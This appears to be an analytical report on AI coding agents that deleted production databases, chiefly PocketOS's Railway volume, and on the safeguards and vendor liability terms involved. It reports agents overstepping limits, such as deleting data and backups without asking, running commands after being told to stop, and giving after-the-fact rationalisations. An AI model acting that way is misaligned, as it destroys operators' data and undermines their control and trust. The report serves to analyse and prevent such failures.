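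The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to control the service. The request contained the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. This erased the production database and its backups. Crane said it took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like the Replit agent's explanation, this reply is generated text and weak evidence of the cause. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the platform's environments keep an action in staging from reaching production. Either PocketOS's staging and production systems shared a volume, or the agent supplied the ID of the wrong one. Neither company has said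 which.

The agent said it had broken its rules, but the rule it quoted was about git, a tool for managing versions of code, and it had deleted the volume with a web request. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* still reported this as a breach of a ban on destructive commands.

The table lists a control for each step.

| Step | Control that could have stopped it or limited the damage | Who could have supplied it |
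|---|---|---|
| The agent meets a credential mismatch and decides to delete a volume | Stopping to ask the user | Anthropic, through training; Cursor, through instructions |
| The agent finds a token in an unrelated file | Keeping tokens out of files the agent can read | PocketOS; Cursor, by restricting file access |
| The token authorises deletion | A token limited to domain changes | Railway |
| The agent sends the request | An approval gate on commands to outside services | Cursor; PocketOS, by keeping it switched on |
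| Railway deletes the volume at once | Delayed deletion | Railway |
| The backups disappear too | Recent backups under a separate credential | PocketOS or Railway |
| PocketOS waits more than 30 hours for an answer about recovery | A rehearsed restore and a promised recovery time | PocketOS for the rehearsal; Railway for the promise |

The first control is the least dependable because, like Lemkin's typed instruction to freeze code on Replit, it relies on the model to comply. The other controls would have worked whatever the model did, although an approval gate also depends on the person reviewing the request. Crane left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post.

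### Conflicting dates and reports of lost data

The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the deletion to 24 April, which fits Crane's description of a Friday afternoon. Some reports wrongly place it a day later. One reproduced by the AI Incident Database gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", but 25 April was a Saturday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026, ABC News) describes Sunday as the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday.

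Reports also conflict on whether PocketOS lost data permanently, mainly because there were two recoveries. By the time Crane posted on Saturday, he had restored a three-month-old backup. Rental firms could use the software again, but three months of reservations and new accounts were missing. That morning, people had arrived to collect cars and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS was still charging its newest customers through its payment processor, although their accounts were missing from the restored database.

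On Sunday, about two days after the deletion, Railway recovered the current data. Both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed this to ABC News, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had "all their data" back. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an intergovernmental incident monitor, still reports "significant data loss". That was a fair description on Saturday, but later evidence suggests the loss was temporary. The often-quoted figure of 30 hours is roughly how long PocketOS had been waiting when Crane wrote his post, not how long the recovery took.

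Cooper said that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Crane agreed, and said that Cooper had stepped in "the moment he found out". That seems to conflict with Crane's first post, in which he wrote that he had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion and quoted a reply from him. Later in the same post, Crane complained that Cooper had not responded publicly. If the 30-minute figure is right, most of the delay came before the right people at Railway started on the repair.

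It is also unclear which copy the data was restored from. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps both the backups that customers schedule and its own offsite "disaster backups". The API's deletion route had made the scheduled backups look unavailable on Railway's website. But ten days before the incident, another customer asked in *Volume accidentally overwritten* (mihaelgirotto01-ai, 2026) whether Railway had an infrastructure-level backup of an overwritten volume. Railway's support bot answered that it kept no snapshots beyond those that customers configured. Either the bot was wrong or Railway did not normally offer its disaster backups to customers who had made a mistake. Either way, PocketOS could not have planned on having a disaster backup.

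### Crane's case and the reply

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, but thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they affected every customer who kept production data there. He objected that one API call could delete a volume without confirmation, that every token was "effectively root", with unlimited authority, and that deleting a volume also deleted its backups. On 23 April, the day before the deletion, Railway had advertised a connection for AI agents, based on the Model Context Protocol, which he said used the same authorisation model.

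Crane bases his case against Cursor on its marketing. He quotes documentation for guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying production, and cites Plan Mode, which Cursor marketed as read-only until the user approves a plan. He also lists earlier failures, including one in December 2025, when a Cursor agent kept running commands after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode. However, Crane does not say whether PocketOS was using Plan Mode or whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. Without that information, it is unclear whether Cursor's protection failed or was switched off. The same is true of Amazon's use of Kiro.

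Some replied that PocketOS was to blame. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* faulted the company for running the agent against live infrastructure instead of in a test environment. A commenter in sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, said that customers would be fine if they did not leave a production key "in a random file". Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had received a token with full permissions.

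This is partly true. The task was in staging, but the agent could read a credential that worked in production, so the test environment was not properly isolated. PocketOS also had no recent backup outside the volume. Railway's documentation did warn that wiping a volume deletes its backups, although Crane calls the warning buried. Other customers had noticed the problem. One of them, tlonny, often wiped test volumes and feared wiping production by accident. In the Railway forum post *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny had asked for a way to keep the backups when a volume is wiped.

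The argument about the token is weaker. Crane was wrong that Railway had no narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest choice gave more access than the work required. The narrower tokens might not have helped much anyway. Railway's *Public API* documentation describes tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one environment in a project. None of these limits which operations a token can perform, so one created to manage domains in production could probably still have deleted the production volume.

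Railway also had recent notice of the danger. On 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS's loss, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had used the same command to delete one of two conflicting volumes and had chosen the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, bypassing the website's 48-hour window. Amazon had argued that its engineer's mistake could have happened with any tool, and antjanlaban apparently made such a mistake without an agent. That weakens the case for blaming the AI alone. It also makes Railway easier to fault, because the company knew that the API lacked the 48-hour window its website offered.

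PocketOS is responsible to its customers for the stray token and the old backup. Railway bears much of the responsibility for how much damage the error did, because it had a working safeguard but did not apply it to the route that software uses. Tom's Hardware also wrote that Railway's post appeared to admit some culpability. Crane said he had contacted lawyers, though how much he could recover would depend partly on any liability caps in PocketOS's contracts.

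### Token scope

A token's scope determines what its holder can access and do. A company can limit the scope to certain places, such as one project or environment, and to certain operations, such as reading or changing domain settings. If PocketOS's token had allowed only domain changes, the agent could still have found it and sent the same request, but Railway would have refused to delete the volume. The worst the agent could have done with the token was break the web addresses that customers used, which PocketOS could have fixed by re-entering the old settings.

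Other providers offer finer control. Cloudflare's *Securing non-human identities* announces permissions that restrict a credential to particular resources, and describes them as a way to manage agents and scripts as well as people. In August 2026, a Railway customer, dimau, wanted an agent to inspect production without being able to change it, but learned in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* that Railway still had no read-only tokens. The accepted answer suggested Railway's agent connection and written instructions telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, although PocketOS had already relied on written rules.

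Railway's agent connection has advantages over a token in a file. The customer logs in through a browser, chooses which projects the agent can access, and gives it short-lived credentials and a fixed list of tools. Railway said it had deliberately left deletion tools out of an earlier version. But an agent that can also run ordinary commands and finds a more powerful credential may ignore the connection and call the API directly, as PocketOS's agent did. Abdelwahab's claim that with predefined tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

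### Delayed deletion

Delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, keeps deleted data recoverable for a set period. If Railway's 48-hour rule had applied when PocketOS's agent deleted the volume, Crane would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion himself. The service might still have gone down, but probably for much less time, and he would not have needed Railway to find a copy of the data.

Railway extended the rule to its API within days. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, said that "one curl", meaning a single web request, should not be enough to wipe a production database. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. When a customer later tried to remove an unwanted volume, Railway's bot replied in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that nobody, including Railway's staff, could shorten the 48-hour wait. This is inconvenient for someone clearing out old data, but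 it means that an agent with a powerful token should not be able to skip the wait.

The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time, and a company that closes for a long weekend may not. It also applies only to the deletion of volumes. An agent with the database's password can delete every table inside a volume without starting the delay, because the volume itself remains.

Cooper also promoted Railway's Guardrails product after the incident. But Railway's *Changelog #0284* (2026) had already announced it on 3 April, three weeks before the deletion. Its two policies, which according to Abdelwahab restricted public web addresses and public network connections, would not have stopped the agent from deleting a volume.

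Cursor's response is less clear. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but reported no reply from either. Its article says that Cursor uses new guardrails, but it cites a Railway blog post that describes only Railway's products.

### Isolated backups

A backup is isolated if the credential that can delete the original cannot delete the copy. Suppose PocketOS had saved a copy every night to a separate account where the token on its computer did not work. The agent would still have wiped the volume, but Crane could have restored Thursday night's copy and lost less than a day of reservations instead of three months.

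Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a file storage service that by default keeps backups in a vault, independently of the volume, so customers can restore their data after losing the volume. Railway's volume backups still disappear with the volume once the 48-hour delay has passed. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* advises customers to also export their own copies, since only those survive the deletion of a volume or project. The guide's instructions for automating these exports set up storage for the copies inside the same project, so an account-wide token could probably delete them too. An account with another provider, which the guide also allows, would be safer.

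The guide recommends restoring a copy as a drill and recording how long it takes. This is sensible because an untested backup may be incomplete or unusable. Crane asked hosts to commit to published recovery times.

### DataTalks.Club and a Swedish television series

On the night of 26 February 2026, two months before PocketOS's loss, an agent deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people learning data engineering. Alexey Grigorev, the community's founder, wrote in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he had been using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists everything it manages.

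Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform treated the production system as missing and began to build a second one. He stopped it and told the agent to remove only the duplicates while he copied his old Terraform files across. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. It then said that `terraform destroy` would be a cleaner way to finish. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. The command deleted the servers, the network and a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic snapshots.

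Amazon Web Services found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. In both cases, the customer lost all visible backups and the hosting company happened to have another copy. But Grigorev had knowingly given the agent access to production, and he saw the destructive command before it ran. An approval gate might not have helped, because he agreed with the plan. Separate infrastructure for his new website would have protected the course platform. The agent had recommended this, but he refused in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

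Grigorev wrote that the incident was "my fault". He now runs destructive commands himself, has turned on deletion protection, and keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. An automated process restores a copy every night and checks that it works. He argued in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that limiting an agent's access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

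The second case probably did not involve an agent. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) relayed the newspaper's claim, from unnamed sources, that the production company Mastiff had given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

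Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the AI claim as disputed from the first day. TV4 then investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the series again. TV4 has not published detailed evidence, but a named executive citing an investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources. Based on what is known, the incident does not belong in a count of agent failures. A backup under separate credentials could have saved the edit whether a person or an AI agent deleted it.

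### Cyera's collection of 188 cases

Individual stories cannot show how common these failures are. The security company Cyera tried to collect cases systematically in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). The researchers gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026 from incident databases, safety research, security news and online discussions of production failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out relevant cases and group them, and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases that they considered verified and relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system had caused harm without an outside attacker.

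The researchers count 65 cases in which an agent deleted data, code or cloud resources, the largest group of direct damage. They also count service outages, wasted money, exposed secrets and false reports of completed work. Some cases come from a single user's complaint on GitHub. In one, a user reported that Claude Code had wiped much of a Windows computer while left unattended for about 40 minutes. This may well have happened, but it is unclear whether it involved a business's production system.

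The totals are also inconsistent, because the three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218 instead of 188 or 344. The researchers may have put some cases in more than one category, but they do not explain the difference. In their entry on PocketOS, they also report that some data was permanently lost, although Crane and Railway had confirmed the full recovery a month earlier. Cyera's manual review evidently did not catch every outdated report.

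Even a perfect list of 188 failures would not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times companies used agents without causing damage. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if they ran a million agent tasks over the period, and about one in 5.3 million if they ran a billion. The trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. The researchers found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they connect to the spread of coding agents. If use grew faster than reported failures, each task may have become safer over that time.

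The list also doesn't show which kinds of failure are most common. A deleted database can take a company offline and attract reporters, while a company that finds an exposed password may quietly change it. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that many cases go unreported, so the true total could be much higher. News coverage can also add cases that had little to do with AI, as nearly happened with the Swedish series. Cyera has a commercial interest in a large and alarming total because it sells software for protecting data and AI agents. The collection is good evidence that PocketOS's experience was not unique. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need to define a sample of agent tasks, including successful ones, and record how many caused damage.

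## Beta and preview clauses in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contracts

The standard contracts of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all limit liability more tightly for beta services than for generally available ones. If a customer has paid one of these vendors $40,000 in a year and loses $500,000 through an agent's error in a beta product, it can recover at most $1,000 from Anthropic, $25,000 from Google and nothing from OpenAI. For a generally available product, the maximum is about $40,000 from any of them. The Replit, Kiro and PocketOS incidents do not show how much a beta label protects a vendor, because nobody in those disputes relied on a product's release stage.

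### The documents and their dates

The beta clause in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* overrides the company's main business agreement, the *Commercial Terms of Service*, wherever the two conflict. Neither document showed an effective date in November 2026.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover warranty and indemnity for beta services, while its Services Agreement for businesses excludes liability for them. OpenAI's PDF of the agreement dates from May 2025, but ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, shows a newer version that took effect on 1 January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, the agreement still excluded liability for beta services on 19 August, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) lists no later version up to 21 October.

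Google Cloud's service terms include a general beta clause. Its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, as of 20 November 2026, add restrictions for AI products.

These are default terms, and a large customer may negotiate better ones. OpenAI, for example, gives a signed order form priority over its standard documents.

The terms that apply also depend on how the customer buys the product. Anthropic applies its commercial terms to Claude Code used through the API or a Team or Enterprise plan, and its consumer terms to Claude Code used on the Free, Pro and Max plans. An engineer who uses a personal Max subscription on a company database is therefore working under the consumer terms. A company that reaches Claude through another vendor's product, as PocketOS did through Cursor, may have no contract with Anthropic at all.

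The table compares the clauses for beta services.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as beta | Pre-release, beta, preview or a similar trial form | Alpha, beta, preview, early access, evaluation or a similar name | Early access, alpha, beta, preview, experimental or a similar name, and anything not yet on Google's list of services |
| Permitted uses | No ban on production, but a warning that the service may not suit it | Offered for testing and evaluation; no explicit ban on production | AI previews for evaluation and testing only, with many exemptions |
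| Warranty | None | None | None |
| Indemnity | None | None | None |
| Liability cap | $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less | No liability | $25,000 or the main agreement's cap, whichever is less |
| Customer's duties | Decide where outputs need human review; answer for all activity on the account | Evaluate outputs; answer for all activity on the account; instruct, limit and review Dots agents | Observe the limits on use; keep personal data out unless Google permits it |

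### What customers may do with a beta service

All three definitions depend mainly on what the vendor calls the product. OpenAI's definition covers any words "with similar meanings", so a "research preview" would count. Google also treats a product as beta if it is missing from the published list of services, which gives customers a way to check. But the vendor alone decides when a product leaves beta.

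Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* (2025), effective from 1 May 2025, described beta services as "not suitable for production use", as Anthropic had in January 2024. In the current version, Anthropic warns only that they "may not be suitable".

Under the old wording, Anthropic could argue that any customer who ran a beta agent on live data had ignored a plain statement in the contract. The new, softer wording leaves the customer to judge whether a particular beta service is ready. The $1,000 limit and the lack of an indemnity have not changed, so Anthropic accepts no more of the risk than before.

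OpenAI offers beta services "to allow testing and evaluation" but does not explicitly forbid production use. It warns that they may be less reliable than its finished services and that it has not put them through the same security measures and audits. This warning is more serious for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent may hold credentials for the customer's live systems.

Google has the strictest default. Customers may use a generative AI preview only for evaluation and testing, not for commercial or production purposes, and may not disclose its output to third parties. Google's general beta clause also advises customers not to process personal data with beta services unless Google's documentation or a written notice indicates otherwise. Most companies' production databases contain personal data, so a customer who followed these rules would usually have to limit a preview agent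 to test copies.

### Google's exemptions for paid previews

Google can lift its ban on production use in an order form or in a product's documentation. It also exempts a long list of previews when customers use them with the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), its service for building AI applications and agents.

The list names 17 models. Some, such as Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are general-purpose models that can run an agent, while others generate music or forecast the weather. The list also includes Co-Scientist, a research agent, and a general entry for "Paid Generative AI Preview Products". This entry is the broadest exemption because it apparently lets platform customers use any paid AI preview in production.

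The exemptions remove the restrictions on use, but the rest of the beta clause still applies. Even if a company has Google's written permission to run a live agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro and pays for every request, Google will owe it at most $25,000 for an error while the model is in preview.

Google Cloud (2026) clarified its terms on 29 May so that a preview component does not affect Google's unrelated commitments for a GA service. Suppose a GA database service includes an assistant that runs on a preview model. If a network fault takes the database offline, the SLA still applies. If the model generates a command that deletes a table, Google can argue that the loss concerns the preview component and that the lower cap therefore applies.

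The clause does not explain how to divide a loss when the preview model and the GA software are both at fault. The model might generate the deletion, and the software might then run it without the confirmation that Google's documentation promised. The customer would argue that the missing confirmation was a failure of the GA service, while Google would blame the model.

### Duties to instruct, limit and review agents

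The contracts also determine who is responsible for supervising an agent. Anthropic's contract makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. Before using outputs, customers must also evaluate whether they are appropriate for their purposes, "including where human review is appropriate". The contract defines outputs as the responses Anthropic's services generate, which seems to include an agent's request to run a command. If a customer turns off a coding agent's approval prompts, Anthropic can argue that the customer decided human review was unnecessary.

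OpenAI has similar general rules. Its older *Business Terms* required customers to evaluate outputs through human review "as appropriate". The May 2025 agreement omits that phrase but keeps the customer solely responsible for evaluating outputs and for how it uses them.

OpenAI added more specific customer duties for Dots, its autonomous agents, between 11 September and 17 October 2026, according to the change history in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*. Under the terms, the customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give the agents, and is responsible for "actions they take and content they share on your behalf". The customer must give clear instructions, set appropriate limits, and review the agents' actions and communications. Oversight must suit the task and its possible consequences. For purchases, the customer must also monitor its accounts and promptly report errors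 to the bank or payment provider.

These duties do not depend on the release stage, so they would continue after a Dots feature left beta. They also apply to "related agentic features", which OpenAI does not define, so it is unclear whether they cover Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The section on Codex deals only with the software licences that may apply to generated code.

Suppose an engineer gives one of these agents a key to the whole cloud account so it can tidy up a staging server, and the agent deletes a production volume. OpenAI could argue that the customer chose the access and failed to set an appropriate limit. Amazon made much the same argument when it blamed the Kiro outage on a misconfigured role, but OpenAI put the argument in its contract in advance.

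The customer can reply that its oversight was appropriate for a routine task in staging. The terms give no test for what is appropriate and don't specify whether the review must come before or after an action. Checking a log the next morning might satisfy the duty for routine emails but would be too late to prevent an irreversible deletion. After an accident, almost any level of oversight can look inadequate, which gives the vendor an advantage in a dispute.

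Google's rules for agents are in several places. It added terms for agentic services in April 2025 and a definition in early 2026. In October 2026 it extended the restrictions in its main agreement to AI agents, according to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*. These restrictions include bans on using agents for high-risk activities or in breach of Google's acceptable use policy. The customer's indemnity now also covers breaches involving agents, so the customer must defend Google if a third party sues it over one.

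Google's terms for Co-Scientist, an agent that proposes scientific experiments, require customers to actively review, validate and adapt its suggestions before using them. Google makes customers solely responsible for this checking, even though it exempts Co-Scientist from the ban on production use.

### The most a customer could recover from a $500,000 loss

Suppose a company has paid its vendor $40,000 over the past twelve months. The vendor's agent misreads an instruction and deletes a live database, which costs the company $500,000. Assume the company can prove the vendor is liable and that the liability cap is the only limit on what it recovers.

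For GA products, Anthropic and OpenAI cap liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Google's beta clause refers to the cap in the customer's main agreement, and this example assumes that it also equals twelve months' fees. If *F* stands for those fees and *L* for the loss, the most the company can recover is:

- for a GA product from any of the three vendors, the smaller of *L* and *F*;
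- for an Anthropic beta service, the smallest of *L*, *F* and $1,000;
- for a Google beta service, the smallest of *L*, *F* and $25,000;
- for an OpenAI beta service, nothing.

With *F* at $40,000 and *L* at $500,000, the results are as follows.

| Vendor | Beta | Share of loss | GA | Share of loss | Gain from GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1,000 | 0.2% | $40,000 | 8% | $39,000 |
| OpenAI | $0 | 0% | $40,000 | 8% | $40,000 |
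| Google Cloud | $25,000 | 5% | $40,000 | 8% | $15,000 |

The company has to bear at least $460,000 of the loss itself, whichever vendor it used and whatever the release stage.

The beta label most reduces the amount recoverable by customers who have paid high fees. If the company had paid $1 million in fees, the GA cap would exceed its loss, and it could in principle recover the full $500,000. For a beta service, its maximum would still be $1,000, $25,000 or nothing. A customer who had paid $600 could recover at most $600 from Anthropic or Google at either stage, so the label would not change the cap.

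The most a customer can recover also depends on how long it has been paying. A new customer that had paid $3,000 a month for two months could recover at most $6,000 for a GA product, even if it had signed up for a full year.

The example also assumes that the company paid for the product. Google limits its liability for free services to $5,000, according to a clause that ConductAtlas quotes from the main agreement, so the maximum for a free preview would probably be $5,000 instead of $25,000. Anthropic's limit for a free beta feature would still be $1,000 if the company had paid at least that much for other Anthropic services.

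### Exclusions that could reduce the recovery further

A customer may recover less than the cap because Anthropic's commercial terms also exclude indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and data. Suppose $470,000 of the company's loss is missed sales and the value of the deleted data, and $30,000 is the direct cost of rebuilding the system. The company might then recover at most $30,000 for a GA product, even though the cap is $40,000. The maximum for a beta service would still be $1,000.

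OpenAI also excludes indirect losses and lost profits, but its GA terms make an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A customer who proved either could recover more than $40,000, and perhaps the full $500,000. Anthropic's terms have no such exception. OpenAI's beta clause applies "despite anything to the contrary in the Agreement", so it appears to remove the exception for beta services, though a court might not enforce the clause.

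The company also needs grounds for its claim. OpenAI promises that its GA services will match their documentation "in all material respects". If an agent was documented as always asking before it deletes a database, but deleted one without asking, the company could argue that OpenAI had broken this promise. Anthropic supplies its GA services "as is" and gives no comparable warranty, so a customer would need other grounds, such as negligence.

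### What changes when a product leaves beta

The higher cap is the most obvious change. OpenAI's warranty also begins to apply, as does Google's SLA for any service that has one. Anthropic's warranty disclaimer is about the same at both stages.

Customers get more protection against sudden changes to generally available services than to beta or preview ones. OpenAI must notify a customer if an update materially reduces what a service can do, and the customer may then end the agreement. This right does not cover changes to beta features. Google must give 12 months' notice before it discontinues a generally available service, according to ConductAtlas, but it can withdraw a preview without notice.

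The indemnity applies again at GA, but it would rarely help after an agent's error. All three vendors promise to cover certain claims that their services infringe intellectual property. If PocketOS's rental firms had sued it over missing bookings, such an indemnity would not have covered the claim, because the dispute would have been about lost data.

The customer's own indemnity may be more important. OpenAI requires a business that builds an application on its API to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim related to that application. The liability cap does not apply to this duty. Suppose a company builds a booking agent on a GA model, and the agent deletes a hotel's reservations. If the hotel sues OpenAI, the company may have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, even if they exceed the $40,000 it could recover from OpenAI for its own losses.

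At GA, the customer is also still responsible for its account and for judging outputs. A company that waits for GA before connecting an agent to production gets a somewhat better contract, but it still needs narrow credentials and separate backups. In the example, GA is worth at most $40,000 to the company, while a recent backup that the agent could not reach might have prevented most of the $500,000 loss.

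### Whether the low caps are fair

Early testing is the best reason for a beta clause. Vendors cannot find every fault in their own tests, and customers often want new features before they are finished. If a vendor had to pay in full for every failure of an experimental agent, it might release the agent later or only to a few companies. A customer that tests the agent on a copy of its database can report faults at little risk, so a low cap on the vendor's liability does it little harm.

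Vendors can also argue that more liability would mean higher prices. If one customer in 1,000 lost $500,000 each year, full cover would cost the vendor an average of $500 per customer, or 1.25% of a $40,000 annual fee. If the rate were one in 50, the average would be $10,000, or 25% of the fee. Public data aren't yet enough to calculate a failure rate for agents, as Cyera's collection of incidents showed. A vendor has even less evidence about a product it has just released, so it has a reason to limit its liability until it knows more.

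The customer can also prevent some losses more easily than the vendor. It knows how valuable its database is, chooses the agent's credentials and can make backups, while the vendor may see only a series of commands. If the vendor covered every loss in full, some customers would be less careful with permissions. But this doesn't justify excluding all liability, because the vendor controls other causes of the damage, such as the agent's default settings and whether its approval prompts work. A vendor with no liability has less financial reason to fix these, although it still has a reputation to protect. Replit, for example, offered Lemkin a refund and rebuilt its database system after its agent's public failure.

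The beta label also warns customers of the risk, but only if the people making the decision see it. A lawyer may accept the contract months before an engineer turns on a preview feature, and the engineer may never read the beta clause. The warning is even weaker when a GA product includes a preview model, because the product's label doesn't mention the model's preview status. A message beside the switch that turns on the feature would be much more useful if it stated the cap in dollars.

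The main objection is that vendors promote beta products for the same work as finished ones. Some vendors describe their previews as suitable for production, and Google's exemptions permit production use of previews that it charges for. Permitting that use falls short of advertising it, and a customer can always wait for the finished product. But the argument from early testing no longer applies when the vendor has agreed to production use and the customer is paying. The $25,000 cap then leaves a large customer with far less protection than the GA terms would for the same kind of work.

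Google could keep the low cap for evaluation and apply the GA cap to any preview that it exempts from the production ban. It would then accept more risk when it allowed customers to take more. Google knows less about a preview than about a finished product, but it could wait to exempt a preview until it was confident enough to accept the higher cap.

Anthropic's clause is harder to defend on this point than Google's because it does not restrict beta services to testing, and its $1,000 liability limit is only 2.5% of the example customer's annual fees. OpenAI's exclusion is harsher because the customer can recover nothing. If either vendor believes that a beta agent is unsafe for live data, a clear ban on production use would protect customers better than a low cap. A vendor that considers the agent ready has little reason to keep the cap so far below the one for GA.

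## Limits that courts and statutes place on disclaimers

For a company that loses a database, the most promising way around a vendor's beta disclaimer is to prove gross negligence, as Delta Air Lines is trying to do in a Georgia court. New European Union rules override disclaimers completely, but only private individuals can claim compensation under them. A California statute stops vendors and their customers from blaming an agent's autonomy, but it doesn't change the contracts between them.

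### Delta v. CrowdStrike

In July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent customers a defective update to Falcon, its security software, without a staged rollout. Falcon was not in beta, and no AI agent was involved. More than 8 million Windows computers crashed and Delta cancelled 7,000 flights, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those computers, about 80,000 would have crashed.

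Delta says the outage cost it more than $500 million (ch-aviation, *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*). CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the contract to cap any liability "in the single-digit-millions of dollars" (Transportation Today, *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*). Even a $9 million cap would be less than 1.8% of the loss Delta alleges.

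Delta can recover more if it proves gross negligence. Ordinary negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, while gross negligence in Georgia is a failure to take even slight care. Courts in Georgia and many other US states generally refuse to enforce contract terms that would excuse a party's own gross negligence. Companies can sensibly agree on who bears the cost of ordinary mistakes, but a vendor that could also cap its liability for extreme carelessness would have little financial reason to take even the cheapest precautions.

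On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court dismissed part of Delta's lawsuit. She dismissed its claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission, but allowed Delta to try to prove computer trespass and gross negligence. The gross negligence claim is the most important one for the cap. Reuters reported that Delta could pursue "much of" its lawsuit, while Transportation Today said the judge had dismissed "the bulk" of it.

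Stempel's Reuters report on the ruling quotes the judge's summary of Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update "on one computer before its deployment". On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The ruling therefore shows that a mass release without basic testing can amount to gross negligence if the facts are as Delta alleges. It doesn't establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or that the cap will fail.

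There appears to have been no judgment or settlement since then. CrowdStrike's lawyer said after the ruling that he expected any liability to be negligible, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. The US government closed its investigation into Delta's disruption in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*, but that does not decide what CrowdStrike owes.

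Passengers have had less success than Delta. CrowdStrike (2025) announced in June 2025 that a federal court in Texas had dismissed the passengers' class action because a federal law on airline deregulation overrides state-law claims related to airline services. This obstacle is specific to airlines, so it would not prevent the customers of a car rental firm, for example, from suing the vendor of an agent that deleted their bookings.

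### Gross negligence and beta agents

In the earlier example, a company has paid $40,000 in fees and loses $500,000 when a beta agent deletes its database. If the company proves gross negligence and the court refuses to enforce the contract's limit, it could claim the full $500,000. If the agent had instead been in general availability, that would have raised the contract's limit only to about $40,000.

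A court that followed Georgia's approach might refuse to enforce OpenAI's exclusion of all liability for beta services, though this is an inference from a rule about ordinary software. The Georgia order does not bind courts elsewhere, and a vendor's contract may specify the law of a state with a different rule.

A beta label could help either side. A vendor that clearly told customers to use only test copies has taken some care, which makes gross negligence harder to prove. But the label also shows that the vendor knew the product was immature, which makes skipping an easy precaution look worse. A vendor would be most exposed to a gross negligence claim if it allowed production use of a beta agent and then sent an untested update to every customer at once.

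Delta's argument about testing is harder to apply to an agent's choices. According to Delta, the faulty Falcon update would have crashed the first computer CrowdStrike tried it on. But if an agent chooses a destructive command once in every 10,000 tasks, a test of 100 tasks would reveal the problem only about 1% of the time, and the vendor would need to run about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it. A vendor that missed the fault in several thousand tests could still show that it had taken considerable care.

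The argument is stronger for faults in the software around the model. If an update switches off the approval prompt for every user, a single test can reveal it.

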